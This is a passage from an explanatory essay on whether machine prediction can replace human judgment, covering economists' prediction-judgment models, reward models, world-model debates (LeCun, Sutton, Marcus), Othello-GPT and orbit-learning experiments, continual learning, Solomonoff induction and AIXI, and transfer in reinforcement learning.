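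Usually, though, thinking causes delay. Let λ be the chance that she works out a payoff within one period, and let δ be the share of its value that a result keeps if it comes one period later. Each payoff she sets out to learn then multiplies the expected value by

q = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, q is about 0.91. When she can work out the payoff at once, q is 1. The table shows the value of her best strategy for different levels of q.

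| Quality of judgment, q | Value without a diagnosis | Value with a perfect diagnosis | Gain from the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.075 | 7.2 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Prediction and judgment are complements when an improvement in one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. When q is below 0.75, thinking takes so long that it isn't worth doing even with a diagnosis. Between 0.75 and about 0.94, better judgment makes the diagnosis more valuable, so prediction and judgment are complements. Above that, a doctor without a diagnosis is willing to think about both illnesses. Faster thinking then helps her more than it helps a doctor who knows the illness and has only one payoff to work out, so prediction and judgment become substitutes.

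Agrawal and colleagues summarize their result by saying that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. In their formal result, however, the two become substitutes when judgment is very easy.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of judgment, noticing hidden opportunities and noticing hidden costs. Without a prediction, people stick to the safe action, and only a hidden opportunity can change their minds. A good prediction often leads them to choose the risky action, and then only a hidden cost can. Better prediction therefore makes the ability to spot hidden costs more valuable and the ability to spot hidden opportunities less valuable. The same paper shows that people with limited attention will leave some decisions to a machine even when their own input would improve the result.

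The 2019 model gives a reason to doubt that people should handle the rarest and most complicated cases. Programmers can write down the best action for common situations. In very rare ones, nobody may know anything better than a default action, which a machine can take as well as a person can. Human judgment would then be most useful in situations common enough to predict but too rare for anyone to have settled on the best response.

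### Learning payoffs from choices

People's choices reveal a lot about their payoffs, although the 2019 model assumes that only people can work out payoffs and that doing so "is not a prediction problem". In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is greater than the loss from carrying it divided by the loss from getting wet. If carrying it means a loss of 2, that threshold is 20 percent for someone who loses 10 by getting wet and 40 percent for someone who loses 5. A program that recorded the forecast and one person's choice every morning could estimate her threshold after a few months and then decide for her.

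Chatbot developers do something similar with human workers' choices between answers. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers the way people would. If the network gives two answers to the same question the scores r(a) and r(b), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as the medical risk score, applied to the choices the workers made. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then receives the scores as its reward, so the payoffs are now the output of a predictor.

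The reward model has no preferences of its own, and it also learns the workers' mistakes. If the workers tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will tend to score confident answers higher. One could object that it therefore only copies human judgment, but learning payoffs from someone else can't be what disqualifies it, because people often do this too. A financial adviser finds out how much risk a client can bear by asking questions and watching what the client does. If she gets it right, people say she has good judgment, even though the payoffs are the client's.

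More importantly, learned payoffs can fail under distribution shift, like any other prediction, when a case is unlike the recorded choices. Suppose the umbrella's owner is going to a wedding in a silk dress, so that getting wet would mean a loss of 50. The program was trained only on ordinary mornings and will apply the usual threshold. A friend who knows about weddings and silk would use a lower one. A language model might too, since it has learned about both from text. Broader training should therefore help with payoffs for the same reasons it helps with other predictions.

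Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2018 that a machine can learn from the decisions people make when they overrule it because of a hidden cost, and that with enough such data, prediction could replace judgment. They expected this to be difficult where events are rare, as with presidential elections, or where privacy makes data unavailable. Workers might also sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them. But human judgment is biased, they added, so using less of it might improve some decisions.

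Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, makes the stronger objection that no amount of data can solve the problem of judgment. In his example of university admissions, an algorithm can learn from past students to predict an applicant's grades. But the university also wants graduates who are inspiring, successful and ethical and who will add to its reputation, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to these qualities.

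Copying the admissions officers wouldn't solve this, because they don't know either. Prat recommends theory and qualitative research instead. His example is good evidence that past records may not contain the payoffs, but it doesn't show that only a person could do either.

### What the economists think now

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in *Prediction Machines* that only humans provide judgment, but they have since qualified this. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they divide judgment into payoff judgment, which means knowing what to do in a given state, and opportunity judgment, which means noticing that something could be improved. They write that generative AI provides aspects of both. If so, the difference between human and machine judgment is at least partly one of degree.

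The paper does not conclude that people will matter less. Suppose a worker has a chance γ of spotting an improvement each time she looks, and stops the first time she finds none. If each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected total is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

This equals M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 9M for a worker with γ = 0.9, so a tool that doubles M adds nine times as much for the second worker. The paper also argues that better tools may make full automation less likely, because automation requires people to specify their judgment in advance, while a tool makes judgment during the work more valuable. But if the tool gets better at spotting improvements, the second worker's advantage may shrink.

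Agrawal, at least, still held the original claim in August 2025. In a conversation published as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), he says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

Goldfarb goes further in a 2026 interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping*. He says he didn't foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He also agrees that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to other decisions. He attributes this idea to Prat's comment, although Prat had argued nearly the opposite.

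Goldfarb still sees limits, because there may never be enough data, tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. One of the hosts, Andrey Fradkin, replied that people have this last problem too, and Goldfarb agreed. His remaining argument is that machines exist to serve people, so they need people to tell them what people want. That could be true even if machines became better than people at everything else, so it is more a claim about whose wants should count than about what machines can do. Goldfarb says that companies already hand over part of their understanding of what matters when they choose an AI vendor.

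The other host, Seth Benzell, raised a case on which Smith and Goldfarb would disagree. Umbrellas usually indicate rain, but protesters in Hong Kong carried them as a symbol. Benzell thought a person would adapt to the new meaning better than a system trained on the past. For Smith, noticing that the old categories no longer fit is a central part of judgment. If an automatic sprinkler stays off because the system sees umbrellas, and the plants die, Goldfarb calls that a failure of prediction. Judgment, in his view, is deciding whether a better forecast would have been worth the cost.

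Fradkin doubted that the system would make the mistake. He said that a current reasoning model with internet access could read the news and check the weather, and would handle the situation better than many people.

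## The view that present learning methods lack necessary parts

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus agree with Smith that today's language models lack something necessary for judgment. But they think engineers could build the missing part, and they disagree about what it is. LeCun wants machines to predict abstract states of the world, Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions, and Marcus wants them to keep explicit models that they can update and consult.

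### Predicting abstract states

LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding his own company, proposed an alternative to present learning methods in a 2022 paper. According to *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), he argued in that paper that predicting words can't give a system the structured picture of the world it needs for planning. In September 2026 he still thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

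Predicting raw video has a different problem. A camera in a moving car records the car ahead and thousands of leaves on the roadside trees. Suppose a leaf pixel is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1) in the next frame. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, and its expected error is 0.25, however long the model trains. With 10,000 such pixels, the leaves could account for most of the loss, although their brightness is unpredictable and doesn't matter for driving.

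LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next frame instead of its pixels. It works in four steps.

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the present observation x into a list of numbers, s(x).
2. An encoder also turns the later observation y into a list of numbers, s(y).
3. A predictor P receives s(x), the action a, and a variable z for whatever the present leaves open, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. It outputs a guess at s(y).
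4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the guess and s(y):

loss = ‖ s(y) − P(s(x), a, z) ‖²

The encoder can now ignore the leaves, but it could also give the same numbers for every picture, which would bring the loss to zero without the system learning anything. Designers prevent this collapse by penalizing summaries that vary too little between pictures, or by computing s(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the prediction error can't adjust directly.

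To plan, the system runs several sequences of actions through the predictor and scores the predicted states with a cost function. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The cost function contains the payoffs, and engineers specify part of it in advance in LeCun's design.

LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model generates text word by word. If each word has a chance e of going irreparably wrong, the chance that all n words are right is (1 − e)^n. For e = 1 percent, that is 37 percent after 100 words and less than 1 percent after 500. This assumes that the model can't notice and correct a mistake, but current reasoning models often do. Errors also accumulate when a JEPA predicts many steps ahead, so the argument doesn't favor his design as clearly as it may seem.

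### Learning from experience and keeping explicit models

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to what language models learn from. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A model might advise a shopkeeper to halve her prices, but it has never tried this and seen how customers responded. Sutton also said that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change the outside world.

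David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed an alternative to present learning methods in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Agents would learn continuously over months or years, and their rewards would come from measured results instead of people's opinions of their answers. For example, a health assistant could track a user's sleep and activity. The user would say what she wanted to improve, and the reward would depend on changes in measurements such as her resting heart rate.

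Language models already learn from some consequences, because developers use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the result. But the developers choose the tasks, and this training normally ends before anyone uses the model. Learning from experience also has limits. People learn a great deal from books about things they could never safely try, such as dangerous medical treatments.

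Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the missing part is an explicit world model, a record of the things in a situation and their properties that a program can look up and update. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he points out that language models can state the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. A conventional chess program avoids illegal moves because it stores which piece is on each square.

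An explicit model isn't enough for good judgment, though. KataGo's search follows the rules of Go exactly, but KataGo still lost to weak players because it relied on a neural network to evaluate positions.

### Accurate predictions without Newton's law

LeCun and Marcus claim that a system can predict accurately without learning how the world works. Researchers can test this in small artificial worlds whose rules they know.

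The best-known early experiment favored prediction. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

The researchers then used probes, small models that predict a fact, such as the color of a disc, from a network's internal numbers. Later probes recovered the board with more than 99 percent accuracy, according to Dubois. When Li's team altered the internal numbers for a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

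A probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

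F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict forces, using 1 percent of the true values for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted them poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

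A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions alone may not reveal it. But the researchers included two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance, and it still failed.

Vafa and colleagues got mixed results when they tested transformers on Othello. The trained network's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. They then gave every board position a random label, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave different answers for different boards. It scored 0.62 out of 1, while an untrained network scored 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. But it correctly named the player with more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an untrained network. The network had therefore learned something useful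 about the board from prediction, though apparently not the whole position.

### Why the orbit model failed

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear fit for predicting a bin's position from the network's representation of it had an R² of only 0.86, too low for accurate distances.

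Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, which is consistent with LeCun's argument. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs, and its predictions became much more stable.

A network that could see 100 past positions still learned Kepler's account rather than Newton's. Probes could read the shape of the ellipse from it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

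next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the force determines the acceleration.

The network with 100 positions made better predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Engineers who chose the most accurate predictor would therefore have chosen the one that hadn't learned Newton's account. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone can favor the less explanatory model.

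But people also supplied much of the insight in the successful version. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass. If the masses had differed, the network could not have worked out from two positions how strongly a sun pulls. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

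In other artificial worlds, networks have learned explicit rules that a planning program can use. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five classic planning domains. STRIPS is a notation that describes an action by what must be true before it and what it makes true or false. For example, picking up a block requires an empty hand and leaves the hand full.

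The networks received only the names of the actions and whether each was possible, never the state of the world. The researchers then extracted rules from trained networks, and an ordinary planning program used them to solve problems with new starting states and goals. Transformers with standard attention failed on sequences longer than those in training, but rules extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences still worked.

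This supports Marcus's view that explicit rules are valuable, but also shows that a neural network can learn them. A network with the structure of such rules built in was harder to train and needed more data than a more conventional one. However, these worlds involve no chance, and the training data marked which actions were impossible, which ordinary text rarely does.

### The reply that language models are limited world models

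Dubois argues that LeCun draws too sharp a line between language models and world models. A world model consists of states, actions and a rule for how actions change the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is adding a token, and the result is the longer text. Dubois therefore sees language models as a very restricted kind of world model, with JEPA at the far end of the same continuous range.

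This definition proves little by itself, because the rule for changing the state only adds a word to the end, and all the knowledge is in the choice of that word. Better evidence comes from inside the networks, as with Othello-GPT. Dubois also cites findings that the language model Llama 2 represents places and dates in a form that simple probes can read. He agrees with LeCun that language models can't yet plan by predicting the effects of actions on abstract states and correcting themselves as they go.

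He thinks data will be the main obstacle to building systems that can. Developers have about 10 trillion tokens of text, but only about a billion recorded examples of an action and its result. The gap may matter less than it seems. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it to plan simple grasping movements.

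A model trained on text about Newton's law of gravitation may still fail to use it where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of those points. They asked for the missing values without telling the models that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

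### What varied goals require of an agent

An agent that can reach many different goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, however engineers trained it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, including choices between two goals. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

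Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In a simplified example, a robot works with a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. For its next ten pushes, the robot must choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times and the goal that it opens more than k times. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 percent chance. An observer can therefore tell roughly how often the door opens from the value of k at which a capable robot switches, without looking inside the robot.

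For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.75 for two-step goals, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 0.11 for 51 steps and 0.05 for 201. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result. A second theorem shows that such an agent can be optimal without a world model, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work, not estimate that action's probability.

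Rare events are also an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the possible error for 51-step goals is still almost seven times that probability. A very capable agent could therefore be badly wrong about the unusual cases that often require judgment.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

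The theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. But it applies to every architecture and training method, so it gives no reason to think that only his design could have one. It also doesn't show that any current language model satisfies its assumptions. Those assumptions cover new goals in a familiar environment, but Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more, including knowledge of what causes what.

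### Training models to predict their own next state

A transformer can look back at the whole text whenever it predicts a word, so training it to predict the next word does little to make it keep a compact summary of the situation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) encourage such a summary by adding a second task alongside next-word prediction. A small extra network has to predict h(t + 1) from h(t) and the next word alone, where h(t) is the transformer's internal state after t words. They prove that if the system learns both tasks perfectly, h(t) is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything from the past that helps predict the future.

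The researchers tested the method on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. An ordinary transformer always predicted a legal turn in the standard test. But when they often replaced its choice with a random legal detour, only 85 percent of its routes were still valid, compared with 95 percent for a transformer with the added task.

In an arithmetic puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33 percent to between 55 and 59 percent. But a simpler method that trains the model to predict several words ahead also reached 95 percent on the detours and 57 percent on the puzzle, so predicting further ahead may account for much of the gain.

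The gain for language was much smaller. With 1.3 billion weights, the best version averaged 59.2 percent on standard tests, versus 58.8 percent for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next word. Larger models might benefit more, but that remains to be shown.

A belief state also does not have to contain the underlying law. The shape of an ellipse and the planet's position and direction on it are enough to predict an orbit, so Kepler's account would satisfy the definition just as Newton's would.

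### Better predictions do not always improve actions

Some recent methods train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after an action, in the hope that they will act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct predictions cause the improvement. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rewarded one version for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third by coin flip.

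| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Match to the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Match to a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on wrong observations became much worse at predicting, but with a list of possible actions to choose from, it did almost as well at the tasks as the agent trained on true observations. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations solved 9 percent of tasks per attempt, the lowest of the three trained agents. The other two solved about 14 percent.

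Most of the improvement seems to come from fixing more basic errors. Before the extra training, 63 percent of the model's steps produced no action that the simulation could carry out, and the model repeated itself in a quarter of its steps. The three kinds of training cut the first figure to less than 20 percent and the second to less than 4 percent.

The result of the experiment with agents may depend on the model used. Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards also raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models but did little for several other model families. The experiment with agents also doesn't test LeCun's proposal, because the agents didn't have to predict and compare the results of several actions before choosing one. It does show that a higher task score after this kind of training isn't evidence that the agent has learned a better world model.

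### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel argues that the biggest thing missing from language models is continual learning, the ability to build on what they learn during use without losing older skills. He compares using these models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes mistakes and leaves. The next student gets only written notes on what went wrong, and nobody could learn to play from those notes, however good they were.

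The obvious solution is to keep changing the weights during use, but this can damage what the model already knows. Suppose one weight w serves two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². After training on the first task, w is 1. Training on the second task alone then moves it to 3, and the loss on the first task rises from 0 to 4. A large network may have settings that suit both tasks, but the loss on the new task alone does not favor them. Engineers can mix in old examples, but this takes more computation and requires them to keep the old data.

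In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89 percent. When they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent. That is a large improvement, but the model was learning facts, which is easier than learning a job.

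In late 2026, the usual substitute for changing the weights is to give the model more text. Agents write notes to memory files and read them in later sessions, and some models accept inputs of a million tokens or more. This works well for anything a person could write down, such as a client's preferences, the layout of a code base or a list of failed attempts. It also leaves old skills intact, and users can correct a false note. An agent that does its fiftieth task better than its first because of such notes has learned in a practical sense.

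Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, like telling from many small signs that an insurance claim is probably false. Including past examples in the input can help, but the model has to work out the pattern again each time. The model also has to decide what to write down and recognize later when a note applies, which already takes judgment about relevance. Developers can train the next version on earlier versions' mistakes, but only on the cases they collect, and an individual office may wait months for the result.

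Some narrow systems do keep learning from use. In September 2025, the software company Cursor reported that it was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. Conditions were unusually good because the company received hundreds of millions of requests a day and usually knew within seconds whether a suggestion had worked. A manager may have to wait a year to find out whether she hired the right person, and even then she has learned from only one case. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning during use wherever nobody can model the environment in advance, and they note that the speed of this learning depends on how fast the agent can interact with the environment.

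## The view that broad prediction grows into general competence

On the third view, a system that learns to predict enough different things will develop whatever it needs to predict them, so engineers may not have to build the missing parts one by one. Today's narrow systems, on this view, lack judgment because their data are narrow. If the skin-lesion network had been trained on photographs from many clinics, including some that put rulers only beside harmless moles, the same training method would have penalized it for relying on rulers.

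### An ideal predictor

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method that would learn to predict any pattern a computer can generate. It relies on a preference for simple rules, known as Occam's razor. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this preference with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers, so the only reason to expect 10 is that its rule is simpler.

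Solomonoff measured simplicity by the length of computer programs. Write the data so far as a string x of zeros and ones, and let U be a fixed general-purpose computer. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the probability of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p that makes U print a string beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

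Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints a 1 next, and the other is 16 bits long and prints a 0. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 1 is 64/65, or about 98 percent.

If a 100-bit program produces the data, Solomonoff's method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, even if the data go on forever. M(x) starts at 1 or less and at least halves each time this happens, but it can never fall below 2^(−100) because that program is always in the sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar result for data that involve chance. On average, the method makes few more errors than a predictor that knows the true probabilities from the start, provided a computer could calculate those probabilities.

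### Adding a planner

A predictor doesn't act, so Legg and Hutter extended the idea to agents. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

An environment μ is a set of rules that determines what the agent observes and what reward it receives after each action. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

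Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff's method to weigh every program that could explain its experience so far. Its planner then calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action under all of these programs and takes the first step of the best course.

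AIXI is a good reason to doubt that prediction and general competence differ in kind. It combines a part that only predicts with a part that only searches through possible actions and adds up their expected rewards, and together they would cope with unfamiliar environments, combine evidence from any field and keep learning. But the theory does not cover the choice of goals, because the environment supplies the reward. Agrawal and his fellow economists could accept the theory and still hold that people have to supply the payoffs.

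The measure is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports assessing decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a coin-guessing game, so the measure would give it almost no weight, even though judgment matters much more there. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on U, because a program that is short on one computer may be longer on another. They doubt that this matters much for highly intelligent machines and simple choices of U.

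### Why nobody can build the ideal

No computer can calculate M(x), because no program can determine in general what every other program will eventually print. A computable substitute could not offer the same guarantee either. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of this second point, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a second program that runs the predictor at each step and prints whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. The second program generates its sequence by a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it.

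Some researchers nevertheless describe language models as approximations to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg finds this description nearly empty, because someone could make any working predictor count as an approximation by choosing a suitable U and limit on computing time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, identifies a related problem. Defenders of the method answer worries about the choice of U by saying that different choices converge on the same predictions given enough data, and they answer worries about computability by pointing to approximations. But computable approximations don't always converge, so the second answer undermines the first.

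In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the measure into a practical test. A tester can generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and average an agent's results. This test makes the definition more useful but does not provide a way to build an agent that scores well.

The theory shows that prediction can in principle lead to general competence, but not that a particular network will become general after training on a finite amount of text. Any real network learns some patterns more easily than others, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether those are the patterns that general competence requires.

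### Working out which task it is

Broad training could produce flexibility because a predictor trained on many tasks has to infer which one the current input comes from. Suppose half of the number lists in a network's training data follow the rule "double it" and half follow "add 3". A list begins "3 gives 6", which fits both rules. If the next input is 8, the best prediction is a 50 percent chance of 16 and a 50 percent chance of 11. If "5 gives 10" appears before the 8, only doubling fits, and the answer must be 16.

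In general, the best prediction is

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | task, examples) · P(task | examples)

with the sum taken over all the tasks the list might come from. A network that ignored the examples would give the right answer a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.7. A network that used them to identify the rule would bring the loss close to zero. Ordinary training therefore pushes the weights toward identifying the task, although nobody asked for that. This is how in-context learning can arise from prediction alone.

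A network could also do this by memorizing its training tasks and picking the closest match, but that wouldn't help with a new task. Allan Raventós and colleagues tested this in 2023. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network was given a series of examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and had to predict the sum for the next eight numbers. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training but kept the total amount of training the same.

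When trained on few tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorized those tasks, and they did badly on new ones. When trained on more than roughly 16,000 tasks, they did about as well on new ones as ridge regression, the best possible method for this kind of problem. Performance on new tasks therefore depended on the number of training tasks, as the third view predicts.

Memorizing all the tasks would still have given the lowest training loss, but the networks learned the general method because it was easier than memorizing so many. Whether it is easier depends on the network as well as the data. The new tasks were also all weighted sums, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks could have handled a different kind of relation between inputs and answer.

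Text contains a much greater variety of tasks. Zhu points out that next-word prediction can teach different skills depending on the preceding text. To continue "It was raining, so she", a model has to predict an action. To continue "She left her umbrella at home and got", it has to predict the result of an action. To continue "Her coat was soaked because she had", it has to infer an action from its result. One loss function can therefore give a model practice in choosing, forecasting and explaining, at least as people describe these things in writing.

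### Many tasks in one network

DeepMind had trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, but in May 2022 it introduced Gato, a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers converted words, images, button presses and arm movements into one kind of token and trained Gato to predict what an expert would do next. A quarter of the training sequences began with a demonstration of the same task to indicate which task followed. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

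But training on one task helped surprisingly little with the others. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari did so in 44. DeepMind also kept a few tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned Gato on them. Its earlier training helped with some, but on the Atari game Boxing, Gato did no better than a network trained from scratch. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but general competence should also make new skills easier to learn.

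Gato was small by later standards, and most of its tasks were simulated control problems with little in common. Language models had an advantage because the same words and ideas recur across law, medicine and cooking. From late 2024, developers relied much more on reinforcement learning to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer. Most of this training used mathematics and programming, so it matters whether the gains extend to other subjects.

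### Does training in one field help in others?

The evidence from 2025 was encouraging but uneven. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small language model on games that a program can score. The model remained poor at the games, but the paper reports gains of 21.8 percent in algebra and 13.1 percent in a group of tasks labeled cognition. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on the set of problems. The same training made the model worse at writing code.

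Training on almost any subject seems to improve a model's mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B-Base on each of four subjects separately, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject was used. Its science scores improved less readily, and its scores on logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it was trained on them directly.

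This may not be transfer in the usual sense. The model had probably been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the reinforcement learning began, and practice of any kind may have taught it to use what it had already learned. Random rewards also raised the mathematics scores of related Qwen models, which supports this explanation. If so, the source of the gain was the earlier training on broad text. A defender of the third view could accept that, but it would mean that reinforcement learning spreads skills only to fields the earlier training covered.

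Some of the apparent gains may also not reflect better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Its score on one standard test rose from 13 to 65 percent, but a model can gain a lot on such tests just by learning to write its answers in the expected format. On another test, where the untrained model already used the right format, reinforcement learning raised the score from 83 to 88 percent, and imitation training alone did not raise it. That five-point gain is probably a fairer estimate of how much reasoning carried over, and it only shows transfer from one kind of mathematics to another.

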